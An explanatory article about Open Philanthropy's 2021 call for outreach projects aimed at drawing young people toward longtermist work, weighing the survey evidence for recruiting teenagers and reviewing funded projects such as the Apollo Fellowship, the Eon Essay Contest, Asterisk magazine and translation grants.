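# Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for outreach projects: what it sought, what it funded and how it was criticized

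## What did the 2021 request ask for?

In July 2021 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy opened a program to fund camps, courses, talks, videos and other outreach projects that would interest capable people, many of them still at school or university, in working on the long-term future. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2021) announced the program and explained what they hoped to fund in a request for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*.

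Open Philanthropy finds causes and organizations for rich donors to support. Its founding partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025).

Zabel ran the team behind the request. She took over this area of grantmaking in early 2019, as she recalled in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). Her team funded efforts to enlarge and support the group of people who might work on long-term problems, while other teams at Open Philanthropy funded the work itself. Open Philanthropy later called this "capacity building", and Zabel led the team until 2024, according to *Claire Zabel*, her staff biography at Coefficient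 Giving. Bergal had joined as a program associate only in April 2021, as Gabriela Romero announced in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*. She had previously worked in research at AI Impacts and in trading and programming for a cryptocurrency hedge fund. According to her forum profile, she spends half her time on AI and half on building the effective altruism community.

The two wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then to do it. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, says the choice of where to help matters a great deal because some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Many people in the movement hold a view called longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill,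 in a later edit to *'Longtermism'* (2019), defined as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists therefore pay special attention to global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from sources such as advanced AI or engineered pandemics.

The rationality community is separate from EA but overlaps with it. Its members study and teach methods of clearer thinking, such as putting probabilities on beliefs and noticing when they are arguing toward a conclusion they want to be true. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on these methods. Well before 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR about $1 million over two years, mainly because the workshops introduced people to EA or strengthened their existing ties to it.

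Bergal and Zabel hoped to fund ambitious projects that could grow and would run for many years. They thought it was "within reach" for EA and longtermism to become routine topics in intellectual circles. In her 2022 update, Zabel justified spending money on recruiting rather than directly on research by saying that most of the longtermist projects she knew of were short of people who shared their aims and suited the work.

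In a footnote, the team behind the request narrowed its aim to increasing the talent available for longtermist work. The team acknowledged that the same projects might help other causes, but it had not thought through their value from a non-longtermist point of view and did not intend to. It was speaking for itself and not for Open Philanthropy as a whole, which also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If a summer school's graduates all went into malaria research, the school might do a lot of good, but this team would presumably not have counted it as a success.

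Open Philanthropy later softened the wording somewhat. Its website described the people it sought as able to "reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future", which put the risks before the longtermist philosophy. The age range and kinds of program stayed the same.

### Programs for "particularly promising" young people

Most of the request concerned programs for people aged 15 to 25. These could take almost any form, including summer or winter camps, scholarships, fellowships, seminars, conferences, workshops and retreats.

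Bergal and Zabel used "promising" to describe young people who seemed well suited to building certain aptitudes, broad skills that a person can develop in many jobs. Their examples were doing research, rising to top roles in institutions, founding or supporting organizations, communicating ideas, and building communities. They hoped these aptitudes would lead to the careers they ranked highest for the long-term future, including AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), technical and policy work on the dangers of synthetic biology, senior positions in national security, and writing and speaking about these subjects.

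So the definition depends on a long-range forecast. An organizer can see that a 16-year-old is very good at mathematics, but can only guess whether she will become a researcher and then choose AI alignment over her other options. The definition gives little weight to her own wishes, though Open Philanthropy added in parentheses that such people "may have interest" in improving the long-term future.

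They expected the best programs to have these features:

- The participants are 15 to 25 and show unusual promise, for example through a gift for science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate.
- The content covers EA, rationality, longtermism, global catastrophic risks or something close to them.
- The participants meet people who already work on improving the long-term future.

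Open Philanthropy had been funding programs like this for years. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a two-week American camp for high-school students, many of them high scorers in national or international mathematics competitions. Open Philanthropy gave it $304,000 in 2016 and wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* that it was especially interested in whether the camp would make students more aware of EA and of the risks from advanced AI. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), partly modeled on SPARC, takes about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19 for two weeks. Open Philanthropy gave it $340,000 over two years, and Zabel investigated a later grant of $510,000. Bergal and Zabel named as models both camps, summer research programs at Stanford and Oxford, and a recent EA debating championship, and said there was room for many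 more.

They also wanted programs much larger than these camps, and especially encouraged ideas that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year. Ten thousand students is 250 times the intake of ESPR. It isn't obvious how a program anywhere near that size could keep looking for unusually gifted students and introducing them to working longtermists. Their answer was to expand in steps, so they would probably advise applicants without much of a track record to run a small pilot first and improve its quality and its choice of participants before growing. In the long run they hoped to support dedicated teams that ran such programs at scale.

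Open Philanthropy also favored programs for people who had few other ways into these intellectual circles, for instance because they lived far from any city with many longtermists. It preferred staff with experience talking to young people about new ideas while respecting their intellectual autonomy.

Their case for starting young rested mostly on the common-sense view that people take up new ideas more easily before they have many commitments. They supported it with Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people who were doing or considering longtermist work. They also warned that this was a sensitive area, because such programs could harm young people by putting them in environments where they have bad experiences. For advice on the risk, they referred applicants to staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement.

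Bergal and Zabel made up five programs as examples of what they had in mind. The first was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for high-school students. It would resemble SPARC and ESPR but teach longtermism more openly and admit a broader range of gifted students. They thought organizers should select students by markers of talent such as science olympiads, test scores and competitive awards. They chose Oxford because many longtermists worked there and could teach, and because a paid trip there would appeal to teenagers.

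The request also asked for a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, covering the field's foundational work. A similar series, AIRCS, already existed. The 2020 survey suggested that AIRCS had influenced some careers, but the authors doubted that it had reached all the top students, so they saw room for others to try different material and instructors.

The idea that sounded most expensive was a one-week summer program on EA in Berkeley, combined with a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates. According to the request, tough selection would produce a strong group, and holding the program just before students began their degrees might strengthen the EA groups at top universities. The request acknowledged that the scholarship would attract people who wanted the money, and proposed essays and interviews to find applicants with a real interest in EA. Essays test whether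 someone has engaged with the ideas, but a clever applicant who wants the money can presumably do that too.

Another program would teach rationality to promising young people in monthly four-day workshops. The syllabus included probability theory, Fermi estimation (working out a rough figure from a few simple assumptions), calibration (matching one's confidence to how often one is right), betting and cognitive biases. The authors acknowledged that much of this would duplicate SPARC, but SPARC had limited places, and monthly workshops could reach more people or different kinds of people.

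The last of the five was a comparatively small project to give a talk at top universities each fall, with a follow-up discussion, about careers in defending against biological catastrophes. Final-year students are choosing jobs then, and the request expected audiences to be unusually receptive for the next few years because COVID-19 was fresh in people's memory.

### Sharing good content widely

The other kind of project had no age limit. Bergal and Zabel wanted to reach many people with careful, high-quality material about the long-term future, through podcasts, YouTube channels, online courses, magazines, blogs or books, including fiction. They cited the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment, and the news site Vox's Future Perfect section. They encouraged work in major languages other than English, especially by native speakers.

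In conversations, many of the longtermists they admired had traced their path to particular pieces of writing or video, and the 2020 survey seemed to support this. They concluded that many people who could work on spreading ideas might achieve more per unit of effort by finding a larger audience for proven works than by making new ones. Zabel added the following year that writing strong original material takes a deep understanding of the ideas, which few people have. Promoting existing work depends more on money and marketing skill, and Open Philanthropy had plenty of money.

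Again they invented five examples, and only two of them follow that advice. One was targeted social media advertising for the 80,000 Hours podcast, to get as many downloads as possible. They considered the podcast good, quick to take in and varied enough for a broad audience. They suggested both advertising it generally to students in fields like economics and advertising single episodes to the people most likely to care about them, and they insisted that anyone trying this work with 80,000 Hours. The other was a website that would send free books, in print, electronic or audio form, to anyone with an American university email address. An existing service could handle the shipping, so the founder could concentrate on design and publicity.

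One commenter on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, was already trying a version of the advertising idea. Under the forum's copy of the request, the commenter described buying advertisements in a podcast app for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, without asking the host's permission. The advertisements cost roughly $5 per new subscriber. That figure doesn't measure career changes, though the price would be cheap if even a few of those subscribers changed careers.

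The remaining three would create new material. One was collaboration with well-known YouTube creators. The request's argument for this was that each creator has a different audience, so a project could pick the audiences most likely to be interested. The other two were an open online course on existing AI safety work and a magazine about technologies that could transform civilization for better or worse. The request gave each of these one line, with no argument.

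Two of the ten examples, the workshop and the online course, were specifically about AI safety. Others would probably have touched on it, but most were about EA, longtermism or clear thinking in general. Bergal and Zabel also thought it unlikely that any of the ten would work fully as written. Founders usually have to change a plan several times as they learn what is feasible, and Bergal and Zabel had not done that work. They offered the list as inspiration and preferred founders with a vision of their own.

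A project that misrepresented the ideas or presented them carelessly could also put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. In some countries, publishing the content at all might be politically or socially dangerous.

### Applying for the money

Applicants first sent in one or more brief pre-proposals, and Open Philanthropy's team invited those it liked to submit more. It intended to reply to everyone within two months. People who weren't sure they wanted to found anything could also apply, and the team was open to paying applicants to develop a plan full-time for three months. It might also help with introductions, feedback or legal matters. People who preferred to join someone else's project could fill in a separate form.

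Applicants could choose to share their form with two smaller funders, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report shows that Bergal chaired the fund, which had spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. By contrast, Bergal and Zabel were encouraging proposals for single projects that would need millions of dollars every year.

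When a reader asked in the comments how much Open Philanthropy would spend in total, Bergal replied that there was no set maximum and that she expected the limit to be the number of sufficiently promising applications rather than the cost. The team's budget makes this believable. According to Zabel, the team committed about $26 million across all its grants in 2020 and about $60 million in 2021, and she wanted to hire more grantmakers so that it could spend faster.

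The request had no deadline. The authors planned to keep the form open until they had funded enough work or decided the program wasn't worth running, and they promised at least a month's notice before closing it. The program stayed open for about three years, until two newer ones replaced it in August 2024. One of these was Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*.

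## Is there good evidence for reaching people young?

The evidence is stronger for reaching university students than school students, and most of it is self-reported. Bergal and Zabel made the common-sense argument that young people can change their plans more easily because they have fewer commitments, which seems plausible enough. A doctor with a mortgage will find it hard to retrain as an AI researcher, while a 17-year-old may not have picked a degree yet. They added that people who know about EA before university can plan how to use their time there, starting with what to study.

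Zabel's own team had run the 2020 survey they cited for both points, so its sample and methods matter.

### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose, who designed the survey with Zabel, presented the main results in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts. The survey was by invitation only. To decide whom to invite, Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisors in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. Under the guidelines, an advisor should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization rather than have the recommended person never be able to work in the field.

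Zabel then adjusted the list using her own judgment and that of a few others. The team invited 242 people and offered each $200 to keep or give to charity. Of these, 217 responded, a very high rate for a survey that probably took about three hours.

The team also gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so that two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. Rose stressed that these were guesses and said ranking people this way felt weird and risky. The weights made little difference to the results on age.

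Open Philanthropy reported that respondents first encountered EA or related ideas at a mean age of 21.25 and a median age of 20, and 27% said they had been 18 or younger. The request gave the average as 20 and rounded the 27% to "about 25%". The related ideas included rationality and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on existential risk, so someone who found a rationalist website at 14 would be recorded as 14 even if she first heard of EA years later.

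The survey also asked what the best age would have been, and 82% of respondents answered in their own words. Open Philanthropy explained that Rose converted these answers to numbers, so "in high school" became 16, the middle of the usual range, and "the earlier the better" became 12, which Rose admitted was arbitrary. Three people said age zero. The mean and median were both about 16, and dropping the "earlier the better" answers raised them only to 16.3 and 16.5. That choice therefore had little effect on the result, but 16 is more precise than some of the answers it summarizes. It's probably safest to read it as "at high school, before I chose a degree".

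Only five people wished they had heard of these ideas later. Three of them had first heard at 18 or younger, about 6% of everyone who heard that early. This is weak reassurance for anyone planning a summer camp, because a teenager who met the ideas too soon and wanted nothing more to do with them would be very unlikely to end up on the advisors' lists.

The survey's biggest weakness is that it collected mostly success stories and captured very little about people who started toward longtermist work and then turned away, as Rose acknowledged. It also had no comparison group. A finding that 27% of successful longtermists started by 18 would be impressive if only 10% of all the people who came across these ideas were that young, but discouraging if 40% were. Bergal and Zabel offered a partial answer, arguing that 27% was a lot because few EA outreach projects aimed at people under 18 at the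 time. But most respondents didn't need a project to find the ideas. Only 36% of first encounters involved a friend or other personal contact, and many people began with a book, blog or website that a teenager can find alone.

The survey also had conflicts of interest. Some of the advisors who chose respondents worked at organizations that the survey asked about, and six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or were closely associated with it. An organization's staff tend to know the people it has helped. This is a bigger problem for comparing organizations than for the age results, but it also matters for the credit that respondents gave to student groups.

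That credit is the request's best evidence for outreach at universities. University groups accounted for 65% to 75% of the impact that respondents attributed to EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40% to 55%. These figures are shares of the impact of EA groups, not of everything that helped respondents. When the survey asked about 34 organizations, bodies of writing and groups, all the groups and discussion forums together received 10% to 20% of the credit, so university groups can't have received more than about 15%. But when respondents listed the top few influences on their careers in their own words, EA groups came up more often than anything else.

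Still, this result is about students, mostly aged 18 and over. The case for going younger depends much more on respondents' wish, in hindsight, that they had heard earlier. People who are happy in a vocation often wish they had found it sooner, and they can't easily tell how they would have reacted at 16. Rose acknowledged two versions of this problem: respondents might want to look like people who had always been sympathetic to EA, or they might misremember their younger selves as more like their present selves. After allowing for both, he still found the answers "a meaningful update" in favor of high-school outreach. Many respondents had given a concrete reason, that they would have studied something else, and some who named ages below 16 recalled already being interested in ethics by then.

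That seems a fair reason to try some programs, but it's less persuasive as a reason to expect them to work. When survey respondents were asked how to attract more people like themselves, only 10% of their answers mentioned starting younger, and Rose's first impression was that no single idea stood out.

### Age and engagement in the EA Survey

The EA Survey, which anyone in the movement can take, provides limited evidence. David Moss analyzed the 2019 data, comparing the ages at which people got involved with how engaged they said they were when surveyed. He discussed the results in the comments on a 2020 post about high-school outreach, after Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, cited them as a reason for doubt.

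Todd wrote that among people who rated their engagement five out of five, the median age at first hearing of EA was 22. Average engagement was highest among those who got involved at 20. He also said that people who started at 18 were only about as engaged as people who started at 40, which would weaken the case for recruiting teenagers.

It was also a mistake. In June 2021, a month before the request came out, Todd reported that Rose had looked at the data more carefully and found the error. People who started between 15 and 17, or at about 18, were substantially more engaged than those who started at 40. Todd said this strengthened the case for outreach to young people.

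Comparing people who started young with those who started in their early twenties is more useful than comparing them with those who started at 40, and Moss gave those figures when another commenter asked. People who started at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who started at 21, and slightly less engaged than those who started at 20, the peak age. Those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Engagement was somewhat lower still for those who started at 15 or 16, but there were so few of them that the estimates were very uncertain.

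Todd had suggested that younger people might be less engaged because the movement wasn't set up for them. Moss doubted this, because the peak was no younger than 20 in any cohort. Many of those who joined as teenagers in the early years had also since reached the ages the movement supposedly suits best, but they were still less engaged on average.

These data don't show that hearing about EA at 16 makes someone less committed, because people who started at different ages may differ in other ways. People who gave up on EA mostly won't have filled in the survey, so if early starters drop out more often, the figures overstate how engaged they are. Engagement is also a poor measure of useful work, and Todd thought a better analysis would compare age with valuable career changes. But if starting at 16 were a large advantage, the data would probably show some sign of it, and they don't.

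### What happened when people tried it

Before the request, several groups had taken EA ideas into schools. The largest effort was Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which began in 2016. According to Baxter Bullock and Catherine Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (2019), its instructors gave 106 workshops to 2,580 people in 2018, its final full year. The workshops took place at 40 institutions, mostly high schools around Vancouver. Just over half of the participants attended a single session of about 80 minutes. They compared a few charities, chose one to receive a donation, and heard an overview of EA's main ideas, usually without the term "effective altruism".

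Teachers liked the workshops, and a quarter of the schools SHIC contacted booked at least one. Surveys before and after showed small improvements in students' knowledge and attitudes, though students may have been giving the answers they thought the instructors wanted. Return attendance was a better test, and few students came back. SHIC invited 508 students to more advanced workshops in the city. Seventeen expressed interest, five came to the first, and two of those five came to the second.

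Bullock and Low offered excuses for this, such as students' busy schedules, a reliance on email that teenagers don't read, and a cold, wet Sunday morning for the second workshop. They also admitted that students might have been less interested than they had seemed in class. SHIC stopped active outreach that spring.

A broader review, Low's *High School EA Outreach* (2019), followed in May. It compiled reports from SHIC, a similar project called Run to Better Days, university students who taught weekend classes, and teachers who ran EA clubs or lessons at their own schools. Brenton Mayer, who had helped run one of the projects, added up the results. More than five years of full-time work had led three students to join university groups or change their career plans. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers, and the projects had raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities.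 Mayer thought this was pretty poor compared with running a university group.

The contributors drew different lessons from it. Bullock thought the work had potential that nobody had yet figured out how to realize. Low judged that it hadn't been a particularly effective use of resources, but thought a longer program might do better if it could attract highly promising students, perhaps through an association with an elite university. Two years later, Bergal and Zabel imagined a quite similar program, an Oxford summer school.

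In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued that people had drawn too strong a conclusion from these failures. The projects were short and chose their audience by little more than age. He predicted that giving a few hours of EA talks to a few hundred random university students would produce equally bad results. University groups do well because they are at selective universities, choose from thousands of students, and keep seeing the same people for months. In his view, a fair trial of high-school outreach would be just as selective and last as long.

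Bergal and Zabel relied on this reply in the request, linking to Shlegeris's post when they said that less-targeted projects gave little evidence about targeted ones. The post wasn't an independent opinion, since Shlegeris said at the top that a bunch of his points came from Zabel. That doesn't make it wrong, and eighty minutes in a social studies class is very different from two weeks at a camp for mathematics prizewinners.

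His argument doesn't give much reason for optimism, though it removes a reason for pessimism. As positive evidence, he pointed to SPARC and ESPR, whose alumni included "a decent number" doing direct work on important problems. Other commenters had different impressions. Ryan Carey couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the rest of Europe who had attended the camps or SHIC and was now working full-time on EA. Owen Cotton-Barratt knew of at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had been through one of the programs. Jan Kulveit pointed out that the European camp had started only in 2016, so most of its alumni should still have been studying. These impressions could all be accurate, but without a count of alumni they are weak evidence about how well the programs worked.

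Shlegeris also recalled that about two thirds of the fairly new longtermists at a small workshop raised their hands when asked if they had heard of EA before they were 18. Todd replied that this didn't look representative. Moss put the share of 2019 EA Survey respondents who had heard of EA before 18 at under 5%.

Later evidence from the same funder is a little more helpful. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reported on a survey her team ran in 2023 of people working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so. The team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. A quarter named a university group, seven (2%) named ESPR, and six named the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high-school students.

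Far more people pass through university groups than through ESPR, which is a tiny camp, so its seven mentions might be a very good return despite how large the gap looks. Checking this would require dividing the mentions by the number of students each program reached, or by what it cost, but Bergal's table gives only the mentions. She also warned that her team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organizations doing the outreach, and that people may have had the funder's programs in mind because the funder was asking.

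Bergal also included some life stories, which she said she had partly cherry-picked. They show how hard it is to credit any one program. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, attended ESPR at 17 and 18 and listed it among the main influences on him. But he had already found EA online at 14, and he later joined a student group at Cambridge and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, without which he might well have gone into finance. Ryan Kidd, who directs the AI safety training program MATS, read rationalist writing in high school but didn't expect powerful AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020. The early reading may have prepared him for it, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

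Jamie Harris's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) covers 63 British students aged 15 to 18 who had won places on courses run by his organization, Leaf, and said they had already heard of EA. Fourteen gave Leaf as their first or main source, seven named Non-Trivial, another program for teenagers, and five named a class or teacher. Only one named 80,000 Hours. Programs built for teenagers seem to reach some of them sooner than the movement's usual channels do. But all the students had applied to Leaf, so it isn't surprising that Leaf came first, and 13 of the 63 had misunderstood the question, hadn't really heard of EA before or gave no usable answer. Moss added that with a sample this small, a result of 11% could easily mean anything from 5% to 21%. Harris didn't measure what the students did afterward.

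### The price of waiting

Even a program that works has to wait longer for its results if it recruits younger people. Shlegeris put a number on this. Suppose that work done next year is worth 10% less than the same work done now, perhaps because the field is small and early contributions count for more. A student who is four years younger will start useful work four years later, so recruiting that student is worth

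0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66% as much as recruiting the older one. The younger student therefore has to cost about a third less to recruit for the two to be equally good value. Shlegeris found this plausible, since teenagers have more free time and fewer people compete for their attention.

The answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 20% a year, the younger student is worth 0.8⁴, or about 41%, as much and has to cost nearly 60% less to recruit. The answer also depends on the age gap. Shlegeris was comparing a high-school freshman with a college freshman, a gap of four years. If a camp takes 17-year-olds and the alternative is to recruit 19-year-olds, the younger student is worth 81% as much at a 10% discount rate. So the longer wait is a serious objection to recruiting 14-year-olds but a fairly mild one to a camp like ESPR.

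The sum depends on both students being equally likely to stay interested, which Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the group that runs the EA Survey, doubted. A recruit from high school has four years of college in which to drift away before doing any direct work. He also suspected that good students at that age are keen to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly, which would make a program look more successful than it is. If the younger student is only half as likely to stay involved, the 66% falls to 33%, and recruiting has to cost two thirds less.

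Todd agreed with Hurford about drifting. An organizer can talk to a college student about a particular job or a move to a city where many people do this work, and such steps tend to keep people involved. An organizer who talks to a high-school student has to hope that the student will join an EA group at university. Todd concluded that it would be better to make the university groups good first.

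He also thought EA had less to tell teenagers. Much of the best advice at that age is to go to a good university, study something quantitative and do interesting projects, and a bright 16-year-old has probably heard it already. By contrast, he believed that some causes people could work on or give to are more than 100 times better than others by those people's own values, and that few people know this. Still, he saw some value in giving people four more years to think about which cause to choose.

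This weakens the main reason respondents to the 2020 survey gave for wanting to hear earlier, which was that they would have studied something more useful. Hurford thought planning a degree around EA was one of the best things about hearing early, but even with full hindsight he wasn't sure what he would have done differently. Another commenter suggested steering students toward economics. Todd replied that mathematics and physics probably kept more options open, because a mathematician can move into an economics PhD more easily than the reverse. If people who think about this for a living disagree over which subject to recommend, their advice probably isn't very useful yet.

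Since then, faster progress in AI has made the wait for results look like a bigger drawback to some people. A reader commenting on Bergal's 2026 post asked whether the time left before very powerful AI should count against this kind of work. One reply was that it counts somewhat against work with high-school students, but much less against work with older people, who often start doing useful things within a year. Another reader answered that some high-school students also start that quickly.

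## What did the program fund, and what became of it?

Open Philanthropy gave out more than $5 million through the program in its first year and would have liked to give more. Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, explained that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited the program, and expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. Bergal had predicted the same in 2021.

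Rose posted these figures in August 2022. He mentioned 93 applications in his introduction, but his detailed count came to 94. About 24 seemed unrelated to EA or longtermism. Of the other 70, his team funded 25, rejected 28, and referred 15 to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund. The team was still evaluating one, and Rose believed the last applicant had withdrawn.

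The success rate depends on which applications one counts. Open Philanthropy funded 27% of all 94 applications, 36% of the 70 relevant ones, and 47% of the 53 it either funded or rejected. If the two smaller funds had accepted all 15 referrals, which seems unlikely, 57% of the relevant applicants would have received money. The first step in applying required only a project description of under 750 words.

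Few people applied. The program received 70 relevant applications in about 13 months, little more than one a week, though Open Philanthropy had set no spending limit and wanted projects costing millions of dollars a year. The 25 successful applications received an average of at least $200,000 each. The same team committed about $60 million across all its grants in 2021, so it must have given out most of its money in other ways.

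### Four of the projects

Rose named four projects, and he warned that he had picked them for variety rather than because they were typical.

The Apollo Fellowship was the closest of them to the camps Bergal and Zabel had in mind. Jason Xiao and Sam Huang ran it for competitive debaters in high school or their first year of college, and planned to introduce them to subjects such as AI, existential risk, longtermism and utilitarianism. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totaling about $321,838.

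A student who attended the camp in 2022 described it on the website of an Australian school, St Peter's (2022). Thirty students from around the world spent two weeks in Oxford, all expenses paid. To get in, they submitted a record of their debating and academic results, wrote three essays and sat an hour-long online interview. If all four grants went to this camp, it cost about $10,700 per student. That is a lot for two weeks, though it could be good value if even one or two students went on to valuable careers they wouldn't otherwise have had. It isn't clear what the students did next, or whether the camp ran again.

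The Eon Essay Contest could reach many more people per dollar. Students read *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about risks to humanity's long-term potential, and wrote up to 1,200 words about it. Neha Singh, who ran the contest, wrote in *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice* that it was open to high-school, undergraduate and graduate students in any country. Students who couldn't get the book could request a free copy. Singh asked supporters to spread the word, especially to students who didn't know about EA or longtermism, and offered to tell entrants about other outreach programs.

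According to CollegeXpress' *Eon Essay Contest on The Precipice*, entrants had to be between 13 and 24. There was one prize of $15,000, three of $5,000 and six of $2,000, for a total of $42,000. Appily's *Eon Essay Contest*, another scholarship listing, includes the question for entrants aged 13 to 18. They had to choose a technology that might transform the world, imagine being responsible for it, and explain how they would protect humanity's potential in that role. The question requires some thought about the book's subject, but a good answer doesn't show that a student wants to work on the problem. Some entrants must have come mainly for the money, as Open Philanthropy had expected when it described an imaginary $20,000 scholarship in its request.

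Open Philanthropy paid for three rounds of the Eon Essay Contest. Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest* puts the two grants of October 2021 at $195,470, down from the $240,000 first published. The money covered books, prizes and essay reviewers. Good Ventures' *Eon Essay Contest* records further grants from Open Philanthropy of $73,000 in January 2023 and $76,382 in March 2024. The renewals suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to continue, though with much smaller grants. Appily now lists the contest as closed to applications, which could mean that it has ended or is between rounds.

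Asterisk, a quarterly magazine edited by Clara Collier, received the most money of the four. Open Philanthropy gave $730,000 in January 2022 to develop and launch it, then added $937,231 in April 2023 and $1,134,769 in May 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus*, named after the magazine's publisher, lists the last figure as updated that September. The three grants total $2,802,000, but only the first falls in the year Rose was describing.

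The magazine appeared in November 2022. *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk* (Collier, 2022) lists an interview about preventing the next pandemic and a forecaster's approach to modeling monkeypox. It also lists Kelsey Piper's criticism of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism, so the magazine did not simply promote its funder's outlook.

Asterisk is still running in 2026, with four themed print issues a year and a blog. Coefficient Giving still supports it, alongside subscribers and other donors, and Asterisk claims full editorial independence. Its focus has changed. Rose described it in 2022 as a magazine of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism", while its editors now present it as a magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area, with articles on local cults and on housing policy in Africa. It hasn't dropped AI, and in 2025 it tried to raise up to $70,000 for a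 fellowship to help people start blogs about AI's future. Four years of publication is a success for a small magazine, but the team behind the request wanted more people doing longtermist work, and a good magazine can survive without contributing much to that.

### Translations

The fourth example was a pair of grants to translate articles, essays and videos about EA into Portuguese and Japanese. Ramiro Peres of EA Brazil described the Portuguese work in *Translations in Brazil*. He applied in June 2022 and received the grant in August. He first wanted to supply reading for a free online introduction to EA at a Brazilian university, where students didn't have to know English. The course had relied on a handbook from 2015.

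Peres and the translators he hired published about 56,100 words, including a glossary of about 20,000 words, answers to common questions about longtermism and a list of organizations. The work took longer than he had hoped. He had to ask authors for permission until the Effective Altruism Forum made its new posts free to reuse. He also paid a consultant to help the pages rank higher in Google searches, which was laborious and expensive.

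Peres asked himself whether the translations had worked and answered, "Well, sort of." The course had its reading material, but the pages attracted less attention than he had hoped. He concluded that buying advertisements is probably more effective than posting new content, unless a translation supports a larger project. This fits what Bergal and Zabel had argued about finding a larger audience for existing work. Peres also thought most of the Brazilians likely to take an interest in EA could already read English well enough, apart from some high-school students. For those who can read English, a translation mainly makes them more likely to come across the ideas. By the end he wasn't sure that translating web pages was still the best use of his time or of a funder's money.

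Open Philanthropy was more optimistic. Less than a week after Rose's update, it opened a separate call for translators. *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022) explained the reasoning. Rose compared a translator to a miniature copy of the original author, because a French version of an essay that has done some good in English should do some fraction of that good for much less effort. A translator can also use hindsight to pick the one piece in ten, or in a hundred, that turned out best.

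Rose himself noted the comparison's main weakness, that a translation still has to reach readers, and Peres's experience suggests that this can be the hard part. Quality is another difficulty. One commenter who was translating EA material into Russian reported that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a test passage, and that most readers didn't notice when a fluent translation had changed the meaning.

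Another commenter, Javier Prieto, suggested measuring the results by delaying funding for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two and comparing them with the rest. Rose turned this down because the downside of delay was too large, there were too few languages, and they differed in too many other ways. He was probably right that a comparison of a dozen or so languages would have been very noisy. He expected to learn more from knowing the details of each grant, but that is a judgment an outsider can't easily check.

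The call lasted a little over a year. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped making grants to part-time translators, after about 40 grants worth around $950,000 in total, or roughly $24,000 each. It wanted to fund people who would work on translation full-time and manage others, because Rose's team had too little time to handle small grants. In August 2022 his problem had been a shortage of good applications. By April 2025 translation funding had reached about $1,766,000 across 15 languages, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. EA Japan was among the recipients, but the total isn't broken down, so it doesn't show how much the Japanese work cost.

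### How closely the projects followed the request

Three of the four projects look a lot like examples that Bergal and Zabel had made up. Apollo was a free two-week program in Oxford that selected teenagers partly by their success in competitions. Asterisk resembles the proposed magazine, though it covers much more than technology. The essay contest sent out free books, like the imagined website for American university students, and also offered prizes. The translations match none of the ten examples, but the request had encouraged work in languages other than English.

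A resemblance doesn't show that the request inspired a project. Xiao and Huang could have been planning a debate camp already, and Open Philanthropy naturally preferred applications that suited its tastes. Peres dated his idea to conversations in April 2022, two months before he applied, so the program seems to have funded a plan he already had. That may be just as useful, but it means the $5 million doesn't measure how much new activity the request created.

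Apollo, with 30 students, was also far smaller than the programs Bergal and Zabel had hoped for, and Asterisk's largest grant was only a little over $1 million.

### From longtermism to AI

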